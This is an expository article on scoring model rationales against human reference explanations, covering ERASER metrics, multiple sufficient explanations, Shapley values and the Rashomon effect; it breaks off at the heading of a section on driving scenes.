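# Many equally good explanations, and what they mean for scoring rationales against one reference

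## Rationales and how they are scored against a human reference

In artificial intelligence research, a rationale is the reason given for an answer. Most work on rationales concerns systems that label text, such as by deciding whether a film review is positive, whether a document supports a claim, or whether one sentence contradicts another. People give rationales for the correct labels, and models give rationales for their own predictions. Researchers commonly score a model's rationale by how closely it matches a human one, which serves as the reference.

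In this example, three annotators label the film review "The acting is superb and the script is sharp" as positive, and each marks two words as the reason. Annotator A marks {acting, superb}, B marks {script, sharp} and C marks {superb, sharp}. A model also labels the review positive, and its rationale is {script, sharp}.

### Highlights and written explanations

All four of these rationales are highlights, meaning words or sentences marked in the input. A written explanation is in the explainer's own words and can include knowledge that the input lacks. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets, gives an example with two contradictory sentences. In one, a race dog runs on a track, and in the other, it runs around its owner's yard. A highlight can only mark words in these sentences, while the written explanation adds a fact from outside them: "A race track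 is not usually in someone's yard."

In more than 90% of the datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed, the rationales come from human annotators: crowdworkers, students, domain experts or the researchers themselves. For highlights, annotators are told to mark words that justify, indicate or support the label, and the choice of verb affects what they mark. They are typically asked for a short selection that is enough to support the label, not for all the evidence, so an annotator who marks only {acting, superb} has followed the instructions.

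Written explanations are harder to control. For two widely used datasets, e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and CoS-E (commonsense questions), annotators first highlighted words and then wrote an explanation from them. e-SNLI excludes explanations that fit any of 56 stock templates. CoS-E had looser controls, and 529 of its items have the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys", probably written by a single annotator. In many datasets, annotators also explain labels that somebody else assigned. Their rationales record what a person would offer as a reason for the label, which may not be how anyone arrived at it.

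Researchers score rationales partly to check whether a model is right for the right reasons. A classifier can reach correct labels through a shortcut, a pattern that happens to go with the label in one dataset. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) describes human rationales as a tool for detecting such shortcuts. Researchers also use the scores to rank explanation methods, the algorithms that estimate which parts of an input mattered to a prediction.

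Some comparisons also bear on whether models reason like people. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, compared the written rationales of human and language-model judges. Where both preferred the same reply, they mentioned or omitted the same themes in 68% of cases. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cautions that a plausible rationale is evidence that a model can generate rationales, but does not establish what produced the decision.

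### Two things called ground truth

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a rationale's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. A rationale can have either quality without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but does not reflect what the model did.

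In practice, researchers often measure plausibility more narrowly, as agreement with a human reference. Whether that agreement is also evidence about the model depends on which kind of "ground truth" they take the reference to represent. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the correct label from the features that influenced the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship. In the film review, the praise for the acting and the praise for the script make "positive" the correct label, but the model might rely only on the word "superb".

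Finding out what a model used requires an experiment on the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove one component of an input and take the change in the model's output as that component's true importance. They use synthetic data because deleting part of a natural input can leave something unlike anything in the model's training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes another method, from Bastings and colleagues, who plant a shortcut word in the training texts, verify that the trained model relies on it, and check whether an explanation method ranks that word near the top. The planted word provides a known answer about the model's reliance, which a human rationale alone cannot provide.

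Scoring explanations against human rationales assumes that a model that predicts accurately must be using the intended rationale, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, states. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that nothing guarantees this. If the assumption fails, a low score has at least two possible causes. The explanation method may have misreported a model that worked as intended, or it may have correctly reported a model that did not. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests altogether, since people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

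### The ERASER benchmark and its metrics

Before 2020, researchers compared model rationales with human ones on different datasets and with different measures. In *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) put seven datasets into one format and proposed a common set of metrics. The benchmark covers only highlights. Lengths below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

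| Dataset | What the system decides | Average length | Did annotators mark all the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | For part of the data |
| BoolQ | The yes/no answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | For part of the test set |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | For the test set |
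| FEVER | Whether source texts support or refute a claim | 327 | More or less |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a reading question is true | 303 | More or less |
| CoS-E | The answer to a multiple-choice commonsense question | 28 | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | More or less |

The last column gives the view of DeYoung and colleagues, which Wiegreffe and Marasović reject for e-SNLI. That dataset's makers accepted a highlight for a contradiction if it contained at least one piece of evidence. A model therefore loses points if it highlights good evidence that the reference leaves out.

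M is the set of words the model marks, and R is the set in the reference. The vertical bars mean the number of words in a set, M ∩ R is the set of words in both, and M ∪ R is the set of words in either.

precision = |M ∩ R| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ R| / |R|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no word. The other overlap measure, intersection over union, comes from computer vision:

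IOU = |M ∩ R| / |M ∪ R|

DeYoung and colleagues apply IOU to spans, which are runs of adjacent tokens. A span from the model counts as a match if its IOU with some reference span is above 0.5, so small differences at the edges are allowed. They compute an F1 score from these matches. If a reference span has four tokens, a model span covering three of them has an IOU of 3/4 and matches, while one covering two has an IOU of 2/4 and does not.

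Many explanation methods give each token an importance score but set no cut-off between marked and unmarked tokens. The benchmark scores these methods by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall as the cut-off is lowered step by step through the scores. AUPRC therefore measures how the method ranks the tokens without relying on one arbitrary cut-off, and it is high when the tokens that people marked rank near the top. Its value also depends on how much of the text people marked. Random rankings scored 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.594 on CoS-E, so a raw value means little without the random baseline for the same dataset.

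Unlike these measures, the benchmark's two faithfulness metrics involve the model's behaviour, and they need no human reference. Let p(x) be the probability the model assigns to its predicted label on the full input x, and let r be the rationale.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that removing the rationale weakened the prediction. For sufficiency, a low value is good, because it means the rationale alone nearly preserves the prediction. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.96 on the whole film review, 0.94 with "script" and "sharp" deleted, and 0.91 on those two words alone. Sufficiency is then 0.05, which is good, and comprehensiveness is 0.02, which is poor. The rationale supports the label well, but so does the praise for the acting that remains in the text. Wiegreffe and Marasović make a similar point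 about a review in which "great" occurs twice and the highlight covers one occurrence. They conclude that a highlight can be valid without being comprehensive, and that researchers require comprehensiveness to make faithfulness measurable.

For methods that output importance scores, DeYoung and colleagues first cut the ranking at the average length of the human rationales in that dataset, so even here the human annotations determine how many tokens are kept. They also offer a version that averages over cuts at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

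The first results already showed that an explanation method can score higher than another on plausibility but lower on faithfulness. On Movie Reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which a network computes internally for each token, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input. Attention agreed better with the human highlights (AUPRC 0.417 against 0.280), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (0.187 against 0.129).

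One system tested on the same reviews selects some words and then classifies the review from those words alone, so its highlight contains everything the classifier saw. Trained on labels without human rationales, it classified reviews with an F1 of 0.920, but its highlights reached a token F1 of only 0.322 against the human ones. The selected words were evidently enough to get the label right, but they overlapped little with the words people had marked. Some of that gap may come from low recall, since the annotators had marked all the evidence in the test reviews and a classifier can manage with a fraction of it.

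DeYoung and colleagues called their leaderboard a "results board" that gave no metric priority, and they did not claim that their metrics were the best available.

### Current use

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use these metrics, often with changes. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report that evaluation of explainable hate-speech detection commonly follows ERASER. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) treats strong overlap with human highlights as a good sign that a method selects sensible rationales. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) drops the 0.5 threshold and averages the best IOU values instead. It also computes one overall score by adding token F1, IOU F1 and comprehensiveness and subtracting sufficiency. A method can then offset low faithfulness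 through high agreement with annotators, the conflation Jacovi and Goldberg warned against.

The faithfulness metrics have changed more from their original definitions. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies normalised versions to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) reverses sufficiency so that higher is better, and for comprehensiveness it masks the cited features one at a time. Its system cites tens of features per patient, and deleting them all at once would remove most of the record.

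The sharpest criticism comes from *ICE* (2026), which compared removing the rationale with removing random tokens across 120 combinations of model, task and metric. Its verdict on comprehensiveness differed from ERASER's in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those ERASER's was the favourable one, because deleting almost anything damaged the output. However, ERASER's favourable verdicts depend on a cut-off of 0.5 that *ICE* chose for the comparison, and the ERASER paper had already reported scores for random rankings alongside the others. The finding is mainly a reason not to interpret the raw score without that baseline.

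Word-by-word comparison works badly for written explanations. *From Issues to Insights* (2026), which studied explanations drawn from software projects, found that standard text-similarity measures often penalised valid paraphrases and missed errors such as "500MB" for "50MB". It instead used a language model to compare each output with the reference. Such a judge can accept different wording, but because it compares against a single reference, it may still mark down an explanation that gives a different reason.

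### One prediction, three scores

The film review shows how much a score can depend on the choice of reference. The table scores the model's rationale, {script, sharp}, against each annotator's. It includes Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, prefer kappa to F1 because F1 changes with the share of words marked.

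| Reference | Shared words | Token F1 | IOU of the two sets | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: {acting, superb} | none | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |
| B: {script, sharp} | script, sharp | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: {superb, sharp} | sharp | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.36 |

The model scores 0 with A as the reference and 1 with B. Correcting for chance does not fix this. With C, the result depends on how one applies the threshold. Compared as whole sets, the two rationales have an IOU of 1/3 and fail. If they are compared span by span, "sharp" matches and "script" does not, which gives an F1 of 0.5. The model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness are the same in every row because neither formula contains R.

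The example is extreme, and annotators on ERASER's own datasets mostly agree far more than A and B do. But most of the highlight datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović list have only one rationale per item, so a researcher who has only A's marks cannot tell that B's were possible, or choose a rule for combining the two. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that a dataset with one explanation per item can penalise a model unfairly when several are plausible. Five years later, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues repeat the warning in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), mainly for ambiguous and subjective tasks.

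The film review isn't obviously subjective. All three annotators chose the same label, and each marked words that support it. A low score could already mean that the model relied on the wrong thing, or that the explanation method misreported what it relied on. The review shows that it could also mean the model gave a good reason and the annotator happened to mark another. The 0 may therefore reflect the choice of reference rather than the model.

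## Theory: why one answer can have several good explanations

Annotators A and B marked different words in the film review "The acting is superb and the script is sharp", and neither seems to have made a mistake. A computer program's output can also have several good explanations, and this case is easier to study because we can read the program's rule and test it on altered texts. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" if the text contains "superb" or "sharp", and "negative" otherwise.

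### One model, two sufficient words

Delete everything in the review except "superb", and the classifier still outputs "positive". The same goes for "sharp". Each word is a minimal sufficient subset, a part of the input that fixes the prediction and stops doing so if one takes anything out of it. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, give two conditions for a subset S of the input x, where m is the model:

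m(S) = m(x)

m(S′) ≠ m(x) for every S′ that leaves out part of S

The pair {superb, sharp} meets the first condition but not the second, because either word can be removed. A's highlight, {acting, superb}, also fails the second condition, because "acting" has no effect in this rule.

Under the rule, "superb" and "sharp" are equally good reasons, but many search procedures return only one of them. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard greedy search that starts with the whole input and goes through the features one by one, dropping each one the prediction doesn't need. If the search reaches "superb" first, it drops that word and ends with {sharp}. In the opposite order it ends with {superb}, so the choice of explanation depends on an arbitrary ordering.

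If the output is 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", ERASER's faithfulness metrics conflict for "superb", as they did for {script, sharp} in the earlier example. Sufficiency is 0, which is ideal, but comprehensiveness is also 0, which is poor, because removing "superb" leaves "sharp" in place.

Shapley values divide the credit instead. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s as a fair way to share out what a group of players earns together. In explanation methods the words are the players and the model's output is the earnings. One adds the words to an empty text one at a time, notes how much each word changes the output when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders:

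Shapley value of word i = average over all orders of [m(earlier words and i) − m(earlier words)]

"Superb" comes before "sharp" in half of the orders, where it raises the output from 0 to 1, and it adds nothing in the other half. "Superb" and "sharp" therefore each get a value of 1/2, and all other words get 0.

A stricter rule that requires both words would give the same values, because the credit would go to whichever word is added last. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) explains why the values are the same.

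The paper shows that with two features, each feature's Shapley value is the sum of its own contribution, half of what the two supply redundantly, and half of what they achieve only together. The same values can therefore arise whether either feature is enough or both are needed. *MinShap* (2026) adds that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even when the remaining features make it redundant.

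In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) allow the word "because" only where a decision has exactly one sufficient reason. In one of their examples, a classifier admits college applicants who passed the entrance exam and also have a previous application, a high grade average or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. His admission has two sufficient reasons, the exam with the previous application and the exam with the work experience, so Darwiche and Hirth offer no "because" statement for him. Instead they give a "complete reason", which joins the alternatives: he passed the exam, and he had applied before or had work experience. A written explanation can state these alternatives, but an ordinary highlight only marks words and has no way to show the "or".

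Their test of sufficiency is also stricter than deletion, because the decision has to stay the same under every possible change to the other features. Both tests give the same subsets for the two-word rule, but they may not for a neural network, and the strict test takes a lot of computation. According to Bassan and colleagues, the number of formal checks needed to find one minimal subset grows linearly with the number of features. Finding the smallest minimal subset can take exponentially many checks.

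### Ten rationales with perfect scores

Redundancy does not always lower comprehensiveness as it does under the two-word rule. Suppose a review praises the acting, script, music, camera work and ending, and a classifier outputs "positive" if it finds at least three of these five cues. Any three cues suffice and no two do, so there are 5!/(3! × 2!) = 10 minimal sufficient subsets. Keeping only the cues in one subset preserves the prediction, and deleting them changes it because only two cues remain. All ten subsets therefore get the best possible score on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and every cue has a Shapley value of 1/5. None of these measures gives a reason to prefer one subset to another.

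Suppose one of the ten subsets is the reference and each cue counts as one token. Six of the other nine share two cues with it and get a token F1 of 2/3. The remaining three share one cue and get 1/3. The average is 5/9, or about 0.56, although all nine are exactly as faithful as the reference.

The number of minimal sufficient subsets grows quickly with the number of cues. A rule that needs 11 of 21 cues has 352,716. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that the number can grow exponentially even for decision trees, which classify by a series of yes/no questions. For one image of a handwritten digit, they counted 482,185,073,664 subsets, some of which differed on many pixels. They concluded that deriving a single one "is not informative enough".

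Their alternative is to summarise the whole collection. A feature is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason and relevant if it belongs to at least one, and one can also count how often it occurs. In the five-cue example, no cue is necessary, and each occurs in six of the ten subsets. By contrast, a decision tree for recognising *Cattleya* orchids has a necessary feature, sympodial growth (new shoots start from the base of old ones). One sufficient reason combines it with fragrant flowers, and another combines it with large flowers and one or two leaves. These other features are relevant but not necessary.

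Choosing the shorter reason breaks the tie for the orchid but not for the five cues, where all ten subsets have the same size. A preference for short explanations is about presentation, and it is not evidence that the longer reason is wrong.

### Two true explanations of one prediction

Camburu and colleagues argue that different definitions of a good explanation also give different true answers for the same model. Their example is a hypothetical program that scores reviews. It returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" gets 0.9.

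| Word | Shapley value | In the minimal sufficient subset? |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | Yes |
| nice | 0.367 | No |
| very | 0.116 | Yes |

By the minimal-subset definition, "very" and "good" are the reason and "nice" is irrelevant, while by Shapley values "nice" matters about three times as much as "very". Both answers are correct. The minimal subset consists of the words that fixed the score of this text as it stands. Shapley values also account for shortened versions of the text. Without "good", for example, "nice" would hold the score at 0.7 and "very" would have no effect.

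Neither definition is always adequate. In another of their examples, a program adds up the scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. The beer has an amazing appearance (1), a good smell (0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6), for a total of 1. The minimal subset is {amazing, appearance}, which omits the smell and taste because their scores cancel out. Shapley values give weight to smell and taste but don't show that they cancel out. They also make "appearance" look four times as important as "taste", although the program treats all three aspects alike.

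Deletion can also create false alternatives. For example, a program might score only taste and link each opinion word to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", it uses the first "amazing". Testing the subset {Tastes, second amazing} deletes all the other words, including "smell". The second "amazing" then attaches to "Tastes", the only aspect left, so the subset passes the test for a minimal sufficient subset even though the program didn't use that "amazing" to score the original text. A long list of sufficient subsets may therefore overstate how many good explanations there are.

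Researchers could justify using a single reference by settling on one definition. Shapley values look attractive for this because they are unique once researchers specify how to fill in missing features. Camburu and colleagues discuss a user study by Lundberg and Lee, who popularised Shapley values for explaining models. Participants divided credit among three people who earn money according to the highest of their scores, which are 5, 4 and 0. All participants reportedly split the credit 3, 2 and 0, as Shapley values do, while the minimal subset would contain only the first person. But Lundberg and Lee do not report the number of participants or the instructions they received, so the study is weak evidence that people share this definition.

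A definition that produces a single explanation may not answer the question the researcher had in mind. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) discusses a function of three yes/no features whose output for the input (1, 0, 1) is 0, with the first two features as the only minimal sufficient subset. The rule "if x1 is 1, output x2; otherwise output x3" fits that description. Here x1 is 1, so the output doesn't depend on x3. If all eight inputs are equally likely, x3 still has a Shapley value of 1/8, because x3 would matter if x1 were unknown.

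### Finding several subsets, but not all

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, designed a method that looks for more than one sufficient subset. Their sufficient-input-subsets method (SIS) requires three things of the collection it returns, given a threshold that the model's output must reach:

1. Each subset reaches the threshold by itself.
2. No smaller part of any subset does.
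3. Whatever remains of the input after removing all the subsets does not.

The method masks features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the output least. It then restores them in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features form the first subset. The method masks that subset and repeats the search on the rest of the input. Because the search is greedy, it guarantees the second requirement only approximately.

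For the two-word rule, the method finds {superb} and {sharp}, which is the full list. For the five-cue rule, it finds one set of three and stops with two cues left, so it misses nine of the ten sets. The subsets it returns cannot overlap, and any two sets of three from five cues share at least one cue. The method also misses one of Greg's two reasons, since both include the exam. Carter and colleagues call their collection complete, but only in the sense of the third requirement. They chose non-overlapping subsets to keep the computation manageable and the output short, which is reasonable for inspecting a model. But a subset's absence from the list is weak evidence that somebody else's rationale is invalid.

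Examining a model's internal parts does not necessarily identify a single explanation for its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm a network runs from those parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. For one fixed network, they found several circuits (parts of the network) that reproduced its behaviour, and several algorithms that passed the field's causal tests. Because they could list every candidate, their failure to find a single explanation was not due to an incomplete search. However, tiny networks are a special case, and stricter tests might eliminate some candidates.

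### Many equally accurate models

Several explanations can also arise because several models predict equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. Breiman (2001) gave the example of searching for the best equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and many typically give an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three possible equations of this kind, with almost no variables in common, and observed that each "tells a different story about which variables are important". He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

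Breiman criticized the habit of fitting one model and drawing conclusions about nature from it. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) concludes that analysts cannot determine which of the good models generated the data.

Later work turned the effect into a formal object. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start from a class of models F, a benchmark model f₀ and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected error exceeds the benchmark's by at most ε:

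R(ε) = {f in F : expected error of f ≤ expected error of f₀ + ε}

They measure a model's reliance on a variable by scrambling that variable across cases and dividing the new error by the original error. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable. They then report the lowest and highest reliance in the Rashomon set, since any single model's value could mislead. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) extends this to all variables together by representing each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each variable.

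Definitions vary somewhat. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) drops the benchmark and includes every model whose error on the data is below a fixed limit. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, allows any list of performance measures in place of a single error. Under all of these definitions, whether a model is included depends on its performance and on how much slack the researcher allows. The quality of its reasons doesn't count unless someone adds it as a criterion.

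Underspecification is a closely related idea about how training produces a model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Something arbitrary, such as the random seed, then determines which model it returns.

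They distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data that pushes every good model the same way. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. Any model trained on those images could improve its accuracy by using the ink. An underspecified pipeline instead produces models that rely on different patterns from one run to the next, and ordinary test accuracy does not show which patterns a given model uses.

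### Two identical features

The simplest case needs only two features that are always equal, x1 = x2. Suppose the quantity to predict is their common value plus random noise, and consider every predictor of the form

f(x) = a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2

Since x1 = x2, the output is x1 whatever a is, so all these predictors have the same error and belong to the same Rashomon set. But they can differ greatly in how much they rely on each feature. If the features have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, scrambling x1 raises the squared error from 0.5 to 0.5 + 2a². Fisher and colleagues' measure of reliance is then 1 + 4a² for x1 and 1 + 4(1 − a)² for x2.

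| a | Predictor | Squared error | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x2 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1/2 | average of x1 and x2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | x1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2·x1 − x2 | 0.5 | 17 | 5 |

If a can be any number, reliance on x1 can take any value from 1 upwards. More data of the same kind would not help, because x1 and x2 never differ in it. A single case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 would distinguish the predictors, since each would output its own value of a. Stress tests, as D'Amour and colleagues call them, serve this purpose by probing a model on specially designed inputs.

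The features need not be identical for this to happen. In an example from Laberge and colleagues, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.75 and play exactly symmetrical roles in the true formula. Of five small neural networks trained on the same data, four gave x2 more weight at a test point and one gave x1 more. That one had the second-lowest error. Averaging the five would rank x2 above x1, even though the formula gives no reason to. A majority among explanations can evidently depend on which models someone happened to train. Laberge and colleagues keep only the statements that hold for all good models, which leaves x1 and x2 unranked.

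Redundancy in the data is also different from redundancy in a model. The two-word classifier accepts either word, so the model itself has two sufficient reasons. The predictor with a = 1 uses only x1, so x2 is a wrong explanation of that model, even though the data support x2 equally well. A human rationale that names x2 would give a good reason for the label but would describe this model incorrectly. Experiments are needed to determine how much trained networks vary in this respect.

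### From models to people

Arguments for using several human references often apply this theory by analogy, treating each person as one member of a Rashomon set. The reasoning is that if equally accurate models can rely on different features, then people who reach the same answer may have different and equally good reasons.

It works well for redundant evidence, and psychologists had a version of it long before machine learning. Egon Brunswik studied how people and animals use cues to judge things they cannot observe directly. One cue can often stand in for another, which he called vicarious functioning. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of pigeons that steer by the sun and switch to magnetic lines of force when clouds cover it. His followers describe judgement with equations much like those above. *Determinants of linear judgment* treats a person's judgement as a weighted sum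 of cues plus error, and the true value as another weighted sum of the same cues. When two cues are strongly correlated, judges with quite different weights can be about equally accurate. For example, one estate agent might value houses by floor area and another by the number of rooms.

People also choose the same label for different reasons, because they interpret the text differently or reason from different assumptions. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) calls this within-label variation. For one pair of sentences, annotators disagreed about whether both sentences referred to the same thing but labelled the pair a contradiction either way. For another, two groups chose "neutral": some annotators questioned whether a view that the text encouraged was true, while others accepted the view but doubted that planes alone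 would be enough.

The analogy is weaker on the criterion for membership. A model belongs to a Rashomon set because of its error over a whole distribution of cases. Two annotators who give a film review the same label have agreed on only one case, and with two possible labels, a random guess would match theirs half the time. The estate agents fit the analogy because one can compare their valuations over hundreds of houses, but most rationale datasets do not establish that each annotator is accurate over many cases.

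A human rationale also differs from a measurement of what a model relies on, because it is a report. We can delete a word, rerun the same model and observe the change, but an annotator cannot unread a word. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, finds that such reports are selective, since people rarely give or expect the complete cause. They are also social, shaped by what the speaker thinks the listener believes, and contrastive, explaining why one thing happened rather than another.

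In the race-dog example, what an explanation needs to include can depend on the contrast. To explain why the two sentences contradict rather than agree, an annotator only needs to point out that a race track is not a yard. To explain why the label is not "neutral", the annotator may also need to say that both sentences are about the same dog at the same moment. The same annotator could give either explanation, depending on which alternative came to mind. Comparing two people's rationales therefore doesn't reliably show whether they reasoned the same way.

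A person also doesn't have one fixed set of weights. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had the same annotators judge statements against both a text and an image, in either order, and explain each choice.

In 157 of 850 paired explanations, the annotator kept the label but changed the reason. The researchers picked these items because the pattern of disagreement differed between text and image, so the share is weak evidence about ordinary items. Still, these cases suggest that a person can be more like the two-word classifier, which uses whichever evidence is available, than like a predictor that relies on x1 alone.

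Finally, models can be equally accurate without having equally good reasons. A classifier that relies on surgical ink may be as accurate on its test images as one that relies on the lesion, and both would then belong to the same Rashomon set. The theory shows that different reasons can support the same answers, but not that every reason given for a correct answer is valid. A collection of human references therefore needs some further check on the validity of each one.

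### Four sources of difference

Two rationales for the same answer may differ because of redundant evidence, different routes to the answer, different conventions about what to mark, or error. Only redundant evidence and different routes give several equally good explanations. Token F1 does not distinguish these two causes from the others, as these constructed examples show.

| Source of difference | Example | Token F1 | Are there two good reasons? |
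|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant evidence | {acting, superb} and {script, sharp} | 0 | Yes |
| Different routes | Two people mark {track, yard}, but only one assumes that both sentences are about the same dog | 1 | Yes, if both readings are reasonable |
| Different conventions | {superb} and {The, acting, is, superb} | 0.4 | No, it is one reason marked in two ways |
| Error | {acting, superb} and {and, the} | 0 | No, only the first is a reason |

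Highlights don't always show differences in reasoning. *LiTEx* (2025), which sorts written explanations by the kind of reasoning they use, gives examples of identical highlights with different explanations, and of different highlights with the same explanation. Several highlights for one item may therefore reflect more or fewer separate reasons than they seem to.

Conventions cover how much to mark and what the marks should mean. In a beer review that Carter and colleagues analysed, their method found three separate groups of words, each enough for the model to predict a positive score for aroma. The human annotators had marked whole sentences about the aroma. Much of the mismatch comes from the choice between words and sentences, and it would remain even if the model and the annotators relied on the same evidence. The choice between Shapley values and minimal subsets is also a convention.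 Both can be true of the same model, but they describe different things about it, so a score that compares one with the other partly measures that difference. Clear instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement, but they cannot remove redundancy from the text.

Error can come from an annotator who misreads a sentence or from an explanation method that gives an inaccurate result. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used software that estimates Shapley values from random samples to explain the same model's refusal of the same loan applicant twice. The top three factors were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. Hwang and colleagues describe such explanations as "internally valid", but that seems too generous when both runs are estimating the same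 values. A larger sample should bring the two results closer together, but more sampling would not make "superb" a better reason than "sharp" under the two-word rule.

Two rationales can differ for several reasons at once. A marked {acting, superb} and C marked {superb, sharp}, which gives a token F1 of 0.5. C may have left out "acting" because C's convention is to mark only words of praise, and included "sharp" because it is a second piece of evidence in the review. Or C may have understood the task as marking all the praise, in which case A's highlight is incomplete by C's standard but perfectly good by A's. We cannot tell from the marks alone which of these happened. Distinguishing valid variation from error in real annotations takes further evidence, such as written explanations or a second round of judgements.

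## Experiments on trained models that are equally accurate

The classifiers in the examples so far follow handwritten rules. To see how much trained models vary, researchers train many of them on the same data, keep those that are about equally accurate, and compare the reasons an explanation method finds for their predictions. They find plenty of disagreement, though some of it is noise.

### Five models of one credit score

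Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula:

credit score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

The four features are independent, and each is spread evenly over its range. History runs from 0 to 50, inquiries from 0 to 10, delinquencies (missed payments) from 0 to 24, and utilisation (the share of available credit in use) from 0 to 1. Because the formula is linear, the average size of a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its range, divided by four. That gives 4 × 24 / 4 = 24 for delinquencies and 100 × 1 / 4 = 25 for utilisation. Li then trained five kinds of model, all with low error, and estimated these values for each.

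| Model | Inquiries | History | Utilisation | Delinquencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

All five models put inquiries first and history second, but the support vector machine and the convolutional network reverse the last two features. Li attributes this to underspecification, meaning that with finite data we cannot tell which explanation reflects the truth. The example doesn't support that very well, because the formula has no noise term and no redundant features. There is therefore one right ranking, and three of the five models found it. The other two rankings look like estimation errors.

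The table shows how a cut-off can magnify the difference between nearly tied features. If we highlight each model's top three features, the support vector machine and the random forest share two of the three, for a token F1 of 2/3, even though the support vector machine scored delinquencies only 0.2 points above utilisation.

### Driving scenes

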